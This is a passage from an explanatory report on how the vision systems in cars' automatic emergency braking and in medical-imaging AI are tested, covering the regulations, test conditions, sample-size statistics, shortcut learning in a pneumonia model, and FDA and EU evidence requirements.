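Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, and dark tests require at most 0.2 lux. The dark tests use low beams and high beams separately. NHTSA (2024) specifies a dummy with a black torso and arms, blue legs, black feet and no reflective clothing.

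Many of the failures in the earlier sections fall outside these tests. The tests don't cover light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, which include street lighting, dusk, and the 10 and 20 lux at which reflective strips stopped two cars from braking in the IIHS test. NHTSA also will not test in rain, fog or smoke, or towards a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon. This excludes most of the conditions that led to its Tesla investigation, EA26002. The vehicle target is always the back of a passenger car in daylight, so a car could pass without being able to detect a lorry crossing its path.

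The track is also unusually empty, because the rule allows no overhead structures and no stray objects, such as billboards, within 7.4 metres of the car's path. In two tests for false alarms, the car drives over a steel plate and then between two parked cars, both in daylight. Neither test would reveal a fault reported in Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*, in which lorry drivers complained of braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass.

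Some of these limits are justified because American law requires safety standards to be objective. Two laboratories testing the same car should get the same result, and natural fog is hard to reproduce. The rule also requires a car to warn its driver when something blocks a sensor badly enough to degrade its performance. That should help with mud on the windscreen, but it is less clear that the requirement covers glare, since glare doesn't block the sensor.

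### The dispute over whether cars can comply

Carmakers asked NHTSA to permit contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass with, for example, five successful runs out of seven. The agency refused both requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had pointed out that no vehicle met all the requirements in the agency's 2020 research. In 2023, one car avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, but not in every run of the hardest test.

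NHTSA replied that this car cost less than the market average, and that the law lets it set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology. It also cited IIHS results in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. That is fast progress, but a stationary car is an easier target than a pedestrian in the dark. In Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, several ordinary 2024 cars passed all the daytime pedestrian tests, but only a system with a thermal camera passed all the night ones. Teledyne FLIR makes thermal cameras and the tests used a heated dummy, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison, though the ordinary cars' trouble at night fits the IIHS and AAA results.

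The rule has since gone through these stages:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 May 2024 | NHTSA publishes the final rule, with a compliance date of 1 September 2029 |
| 26 November 2024 | NHTSA clarifies the warning signals and corrects the test with the hidden child, but keeps the no-contact requirement |
| 11 December 2024 | NHTSA publishes a further amendment |
| 17 January 2025 | The Alliance asks a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule |
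| 27 January 2025 | NHTSA delays the November amendments from that day to 20 March |
| 28 February 2025 | The court puts the case on hold at the government's request |
| 24 November 2026 | NHTSA proposes a new compliance date of 1 September 2031 |

The court dates come from National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, and the new effective date comes from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025). NHTSA is still taking comments on the delay, although the title of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that the delay is final. In early December 2026, the legal deadline was still 2029 (2030 for small manufacturers), and no court had issued a decision on the rule itself.

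NHTSA now says the technology has not progressed as much as expected. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models found difficulties at high speed and in low light, though the announcement gives no figures. The Alliance argues that the rule would make cars brake unpredictably, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* called the extra two years "an unnecessary delay". The low-light failures support both sides. Carmakers still have work to do, but a strict rule could save the most lives in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

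### Night tests in Europe and at the IIHS

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, can't keep a car off the market, but carmakers want its stars. It began using Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) in January 2026. MathWorks, whose software simulates the tests, lists four pedestrian scenarios that take place both by day and at night. They compare with the American tests as follows:

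| Tested at night | FMVSS No. 127 | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult crossing | from one side | from one side | from both sides |
| Adult walking along the road | yes | yes | yes |
| Adult standing still | yes | no | no |
| Child coming out from behind parked cars | no | no | yes |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tests cars at 20 and 40 km/h with an adult dummy crossing the road, and at 40 and 60 km/h with an adult dummy walking along it. It gives partial credit to a car that slows down but still hits the dummy, though hitting it would be a failure under the US safety standard FMVSS No. 127.

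Euro NCAP's bigger change is to vary the test conditions. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* describes how the braking tests have expanded since 2014 from simple low-speed rear-end collisions to a broad range of situations. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds changes in speed, starting position, clutter, obstruction and glare. According to *Mastering Euro NCAP 2026*, a guide from the test equipment seller Humanetics, one car-to-car scenario has grown from 4 variations to 77. Clothing is not one of the categories varied, so a car that brakes only for dark clothes could still do well.

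Laboratories use these variations to check the carmaker's performance claims. If the claims are wrong for 10% of the conditions and a laboratory checks ten at random, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one error. Spot checks are therefore good at catching widespread exaggeration but can easily miss a single bad combination of conditions.

### Failures without a broken part

The older safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a sensor that stops working. But the cars in the clothing test had no known fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

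ISO 21448 divides driving situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Engineers try to make the known hazards rare or harmless, and search for unknown ones so they can do the same with those. Reflective strips may have been an unknown hazard for Honda and Mazda until IIHS published its test.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, treats a trained model's training and test data as part of the safety design, so developers have to specify what the data must contain and look for gaps. For a pedestrian detector, they might require pictures of people in reflective clothing at several light levels. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

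UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough in a stated environment, with evidence for each step. A claim that the car detects pedestrians at night, for example, would need support from separate claims about clothing, lighting and posture. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark or a number of test miles, so a carmaker could base a tidy argument on weak tests, and much depends on how rigorously an independent assessor questions it.

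American law does not require carmakers to follow any of the three. NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, but withdrew it in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Low sun behind a pale vehicle

Under ISO 21448, engineers first define what the car should do, such as brake by itself from 80 km/h for a stopped vehicle. That vehicle might be a white van with the sun low behind it. If the system takes half a second to react and the car then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 42 metres to stop, so the detector has to find the van from at least that far away.

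Testers next assess the harm that could result if the vision system fails. A crash at 80 km/h could kill someone, and the driver is a poor backup when the sun blinds the camera, because it dazzles the driver too.

The third step is to find the weakness in the design and the conditions that expose it. The back of the van is in shade, and if it receives 5,000 lux from the rest of the sky and reflects 75%, its luminance is about 1,190 cd/m². Against a sky of 3,000 cd/m², that is a contrast of −0.60, which a camera can record easily. If sunlight scattered in the lens adds 8,000 cd/m² to both, the contrast falls to −0.16. In the same glare, a dark van that reflects 5% would have a contrast of −0.27, so pale paint makes the problem worse. The detector's training data may also include few such pictures.

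The engineers then change the design, for example by shading the lens, adding training pictures taken towards the sun, letting radar trigger the brakes, or making the car slow down when much of the image is clipped. Slowing down reduces the danger even if the detector never improves.

Engineers then set a target, such as fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 approaches, and test the known hazard with the sun at different heights, several shades of paint, and clean and dirty windscreens. They also drive on ordinary roads to look for conditions nobody listed, such as sunlight reflected from a wet road. Finally, they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and keep watching for failures after the car goes on sale.

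If a million cars each meet this situation ten times a year, a target of 1 failure in 1,000 allows 10,000 failures to brake a year. The company would be relying on dazzled drivers to prevent most of the crashes.

### How many runs are enough?

If a car fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

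The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that gives a simple rule:

upper limit on failure rate ≈ 3 / n

Showing that a car fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 4,700. Small tests show very little: three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 63%, and five with 45%. (The exact formula is needed here, because 3/n is too rough for so few runs.)

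Five kinds of light, four outfits and three backgrounds make 60 combinations, and testing each 3,000 times takes 180,000 runs. At ten minutes a run, testing on one track for eight hours a night would take more than ten years. Even then, if every combination had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about 3 of the 60 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident that all 60 fail less often than that, the carmaker would need about 7,100 runs of each without a failure, or about 425,000 in total.

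Testing in low sun takes even longer. In March at the latitude of New York, the sun is less than 15 degrees high for about 80 minutes after sunrise and another 80 before sunset. At five minutes a run, a clear day allows 32 runs, so 3,000 runs would take 94 clear days.

Spreading 3,000 runs evenly over the 60 combinations requires less testing, but it checks only the average failure rate. If there are no failures, that average is below 1 in 1,000. Each combination has had only 50 runs, however, so its own failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. A car that failed in 5% of runs with one combination and never with the other 59 would have an average failure rate of 0.08%, which is within the target.

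Test runs must also be independent, but repeated runs often aren't. A detector produces the same output for the same image, so driving toward one jacket 3,000 times in one evening reveals little about whether it will detect other jackets.

Short tests are much better at finding serious weaknesses than at ruling them out. If a dummy's outfit makes a car fail 30% of the time, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. Engineers can learn more from each run by recording how far away the car detected the dummy, as well as whether it hit it. A car that usually needs 42 metres to stop and detects the dummy at 45 has passed with only 3 metres to spare.

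### Simulation

Engineers can simulate 180,000 approaches without a test track, changing one pedestrian's jacket at a time and placing the sun wherever they want. But the results describe only the simulated camera and street. If the software leaves out light scattered inside the lens, a white van that this light could hide from a real camera will remain visible in every run, and the car will appear safe.

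Simulated images can be realistic enough to be useful. In *Neural Network Generalization* (2020), Liu, Lian and colleagues trained car detectors on one set of images and tested them on another. Accuracy fell about as much when they switched between real photographs and carefully simulated ones as when they switched between photographs from two different real cameras. However, the loss between two real cameras can itself be large, and average accuracy on ordinary scenes is weak evidence about accuracy on the rare scenes that matter here.

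Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested the whole car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated encounters with pedestrians and repeated a selection of them on a real track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulation was a good way to find unsafe cases, but it was far too inaccurate to show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because about 1 in 15 of its "safe" cases were unsafe on the track. These rates are rough because the researchers repeated only a small number of cases.

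A carmaker could use simulation to search all 60 combinations, then test the worst few on a track. It should also track-test some that the simulation rates as safe, since only those can reveal failures the simulation misses.

### Average crash rates and concentrated risk

Someone could object that what matters is whether a vehicle causes fewer injuries overall, not whether its failures are odd, since people also drive badly in low sun. The best evidence for this view comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that these taxis had 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

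Waymo staff led the study, and comparisons with human drivers depend on how many minor crashes people fail to report. Neither problem is likely to explain differences this large. A regulator that kept such cars off the road until they passed tests in every combination of lighting and pedestrian clothing would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

However, the result applies only to Waymo's cars, which have lidar and radar as well as cameras, and to the cities where they drove. It can't be assumed to hold for cars that rely on cameras alone, or for unlit country roads. Deaths are also too rare for the data to show how the cars' fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that, by the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no worse than that of American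 drivers.

Good average results can hide poor performance in particular conditions. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled its software that December. No child was hurt, so the problem did not show up in crash statistics. Similarly, Cicchino found that automatic braking in ordinary cars had a clear benefit overall but none on unlit roads.

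Suppose 100 pedestrian crashes would normally happen over some distance, 2 of them involving people in reflective clothing. A new braking system prevents half of the other 98 crashes but doubles the number involving reflective clothing. The total falls from 100 to 53, but people who wear reflective clothing, such as road workers, face twice the risk from a system they didn't choose. A rise from 2 crashes to 4 is too small to notice in crash records, but ten test runs on a track could well reveal the fault.

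A system's average crash rate across all conditions is the right measure for deciding whether it should be on the road at all, but a poor guide to where it should be allowed to operate or what its maker should fix first. To inform those decisions, carmakers would have to publish crashes and distance driven separately for darkness, glare and fog. NHTSA is still trying to get such figures from Tesla.

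## Testing vision systems for medical diagnosis

In medicine, too, a good average can be misleading, because a model may be recognising where an image comes from rather than what is wrong with the patient. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

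### A model that could tell hospitals apart

The researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. They tested it on other patients from the same two hospitals, and then on patients from Indiana:

| Test X-rays | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

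The model did much better on the two hospitals' X-rays together than on either hospital's alone. This is possible because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%). Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases, and NIH supplied about 80% of the other X-rays. Someone who labelled every Mount Sinai X-ray "pneumonia" and every NIH X-ray "healthy" would therefore find 91% of the cases and clear 80% of the rest. For a yes-or-no rule, the area under the curve is the average of those two shares:

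area under the curve = (0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues got almost exactly this result, 0.861, when they ranked the test X-rays by hospital and ignored the pictures.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal left-right marker like the one described in the first section. Covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

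A network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency patients from those on its wards without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive held the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images. A radiologist would see it at once but would not treat it as evidence of pneumonia.

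To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built new training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the area under the curve was 0.739 for the two hospitals and 0.732 for Indiana, which supplied no training data. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it rose to 0.899 for the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 for Indiana. Using the difference in rates as a shortcut improved the model's test result at the hospitals that supplied the training data and probably made the model worse everywhere else.

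### External validation

External validation tests a model on images from hospitals that contributed nothing to its training. Internal validation uses new patients from the same hospitals, so any shortcut that works in the training images also works in the test. In the original experiment, external validation mainly showed that the score of 0.931 had overstated how well the model could detect pneumonia. The model was about as good in Indiana as it was within Mount Sinai.

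The model was not accurate enough on the Indiana X-rays to be used for screening. With the threshold set to find at least 95% of the pneumonia cases there, it cleared only 23% of the patients without pneumonia. The Indiana result is also imprecise, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia. The true area under the curve could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

External validation doesn't reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube. Such a model would pass a test at any hospital that treats patients this way, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. To detect this, testers would have to report results separately for X-rays taken before treatment.

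A good external result may also not apply to a hospital with different patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* describes a test of a commercial program on 948 emergency patients with breathing difficulties. The program found 95.4% of the cases and cleared 66.0% of the other patients, and 80% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that about 59% of the patients had signs of pneumonia. If only 1% had them, as in Indiana, fewer than 3% of the program's alarms would be correct.

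### What American regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most image-reading products onto the market without a new clinical study. Under the 510(k) route, a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. A product with no such predecessor needs a stricter review. One option is the De Novo route, which requires the company to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, according to the 2026 article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

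Testing a new program by comparing it with an existing product can let the same weaknesses through. If both programs fail on slightly blurred mammograms, they are equivalent in that respect, even if radiologists read the same images without trouble. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that FDA rules even allow comparison with a product that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

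The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes what an application should contain and how a company should manage risks throughout a product's life. It also includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for, what data its developers used and how well it performs.

These are still proposals. For fiscal year 2026, the FDA put the guidance on a list of documents to finish if resources permitted. On 1 October 2026, it made the final version a top priority for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even when final, the guidance will not be legally binding.

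The rules for updating models are more developed. Under a predetermined change control plan, a company describes how it intends to change a model and how it will test each change. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. A company could use such a plan to retrain a skin classifier that reacts to surgical ink. But retraining can make a model worse at something else, as ImageNet-X showed for pose, so a good plan would repeat every earlier test, not only the one the model failed.

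In other ways the FDA has become less demanding. In January 2026 it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, though software that analyses medical images still counts as a medical device, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). In August it published a discussion paper on generative AI, including multimodal models. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

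### What European regulators ask for

In the European Union, a medical device must meet the Medical Device Regulation. For most image-reading software, an independent organisation called a notified body has to check that it does. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems in such devices as high-risk and adds duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these cover data quality, accuracy, robustness, human oversight and monitoring after release.

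Those duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed their start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Makers of medical devices had asked for an exemption and did not get one, but the European Commission can now limit particular AI Act duties where the device rules already give equal protection.

The duties could change before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device rules so that the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. Taylor Wessing described that revision as still to come in the spring of 2026.

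### The evidence behind cleared products

Windecker and colleagues examined the FDA's public documents for all 903 AI-enabled devices on its list in August 2024. About three-quarters were for radiology, and 97.1% had come through the 510(k) route. The documents mention a clinical performance study for 505 of them:

| Evidence in the public documents | Devices | Share of the 505 |
| --- | --- | --- |
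| Prospective study without randomisation | 41 | 8.1% |
| Randomised trial | 12 | 2.4% |
| Separate results for men and women | 145 | 28.7% |
| Separate results by age | 117 | 23.2% |
| Sensitivity | 183 | 36.2% |

A prospective study enrols patients before anyone knows the results, instead of reanalysing old images. For 193 devices, the only study reanalysed old images, and for another 259 the public documents do not give the study design. Companies may have shown the FDA more than these documents contain, and some listed products do not diagnose anything. But a hospital choosing a mammography program can use only what is public, which for most products does not include how many cancers the program misses.

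The count of subgroup results covers only sex and age. It leaves out breast density, skin tone and scanner make, which matter more for the errors in the last two sections. A similar count is not possible for Europe because the EU has no public list of its AI-enabled devices.

Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of recall records a few months later, which found 60 recalled devices out of 950. Some had several recalls, for a total of 182. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 recalls. Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance.

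Devices without clinical evidence seem to be recalled more often. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for these devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 903 devices and found that 7.8% of those without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. However, products that include hardware were also recalled far more often than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%). After adjusting for differences like this, the study estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% for a typical device without a clinical study and 3.7% for one with a study. Both estimates are so uncertain that there may be no real difference.

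A low rate of product recalls is also weak evidence that a model reads images well. A company can recall a product only after somebody notices a fault, and a missed cancer may not be found for two years.

### How many women a subgroup test needs

Subgroup results are rare partly because they need so many patients. Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, that 10% of women have extremely dense breasts, and that the risk is the same for everyone. A company that wants 100 cancers in extremely dense breasts then has to screen:

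women needed = 100 / (0.006 × 0.10) ≈ 167,000

Even a test on 100 cancers gives only a rough estimate of the software's sensitivity. If the software finds 71 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 62% to 80%. If it finds all 100, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% by the 3/n rule. By the same calculation, the 105,915 women in the Swedish MASAI trial would have had about 64 cancers in extremely dense breasts, or 32 in each half of the trial, which is why its results for that group are uncertain.

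Women with dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer. If their risk is twice the average, the company needs only about 83,000 women. But errors in this group do more harm, because at a sensitivity of 71%, screening would miss 3.5 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 women at average risk.

The company also has to follow the women until their next screening. Otherwise it leaves out interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and accounted for nearly all of the software's loss of accuracy in dense breasts in the Norwegian data.

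Measuring false alarms takes far fewer women, because nearly everyone screened is healthy. Among 10,000 women, about 1,000 would have extremely dense breasts, which is enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 10% to within 2 percentage points. A company can also find 100 suitable cancers in hospital archives without screening anyone new. Archives are good for comparing programs, but they cannot show how radiologists would act on a program's marks when only 6 women in 1,000 have cancer.

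### What each kind of test can find

| Method | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stress test | Dependence on contrast, sharpness, colour or marks in the picture | Shortcuts that nobody thought to test |
| Subgroup reporting | Poor results for one kind of patient, tissue or scanner | Problems in small groups, or in groups that nobody recorded |
| Randomised trial | Harm that arises when doctors use the software | Rare failures, and the reasons for them |
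| Monitoring after release | Changes in patients, scanners or software | Missed disease that nobody connects with the software |

In a stress test, engineers change one property of an image, such as its contrast, and run the model again. Because they compare each image with an altered copy of itself, even a small test can be informative. Suppose a program finds 85 of 100 cancers in sharp mammograms and 76 in blurred copies, missing ten it had found before and finding one it had missed. If blur made no difference, a split at least this uneven between losses and gains would happen in only about one in 85 tests. If the sharp and blurred images came from two separate groups of 100 women with cancer, a gap at least this large would happen by chance about one time in nine.

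A stress test can identify errors that radiologists do not make, but only if radiologists read the altered images too. If they also fail, the change may have destroyed the information needed for the diagnosis, as severe blur did with tiny calcium specks. Stress tests also depend on someone suspecting the right feature of the image. An engineer who covered the metal markers in the pneumonia X-rays might have seen little change in the model's results and wrongly concluded that it had no shortcut.

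Reporting results by subgroup works even without a theory about what causes a model's errors, as long as the hospital has recorded the right details. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) broke down a model's results by how technicians had taken the X-rays as well as by patients' age, sex and health. A breakdown by scanner would have been a useful warning at Mount Sinai.

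Randomised trials measure the whole diagnostic process, including whether radiologists search less carefully when the software marks nothing. But they are slow, and a company may have updated its model before the results appear. A trial can also show an overall benefit even if the software fails on images from one type of scanner.

Of these methods, only monitoring can detect changes after a product goes on sale. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model had an area under the curve of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on a second, generally more recent set from the same institution. The two periods overlap, so the passage of time may not be the only reason for the drop.

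A hospital can detect some changes in a program's behavior long before it knows which patients were ill. If a program normally flags 8% of mammograms, it should flag about 40 of the next 500, give or take about 12. If it flags 70 just after a scanner update, someone should investigate. Missed cancers are much harder to track. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of problem reports, along with safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing about 826 of the 903 devices. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that companies had recalled, so a hospital relying on these sources would have seen no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

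### The cost of asking for more

Companies can fairly object that all this testing would keep useful products from patients. The FDA authorised 331 AI-enabled devices in 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). Testing each one in a trial as large as MASAI would require about 35 million patients. Two-thirds of the companies on the FDA's list have only one device there, and many could not afford such a trial. Delay also harms patients. In MASAI, screening with software found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a one-year delay in a programme that screens 500,000 women a year would mean about 700 later diagnoses, though a few of those cancers might never have caused harm.

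This is a strong argument against requiring a large trial for every product, but a weak one against stress tests and external validation, which can use images that hospitals already have. It also doesn't justify leaving out results by age, density or scanner when the company has already collected them. The cost of large subgroups could also be shared. An independent body could collect images of a few hundred cancers in dense breasts once and test every company's program on them, as long as it kept the images secret so nobody could train on them.

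Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company provides confirming evidence. Patients would get the product sooner, and the company could collect results from ordinary use instead of paying for a separate trial. With mammography software, hospitals would have to link each woman's score to any later cancer diagnosis, because otherwise the evidence would leave out cancers the software missed.
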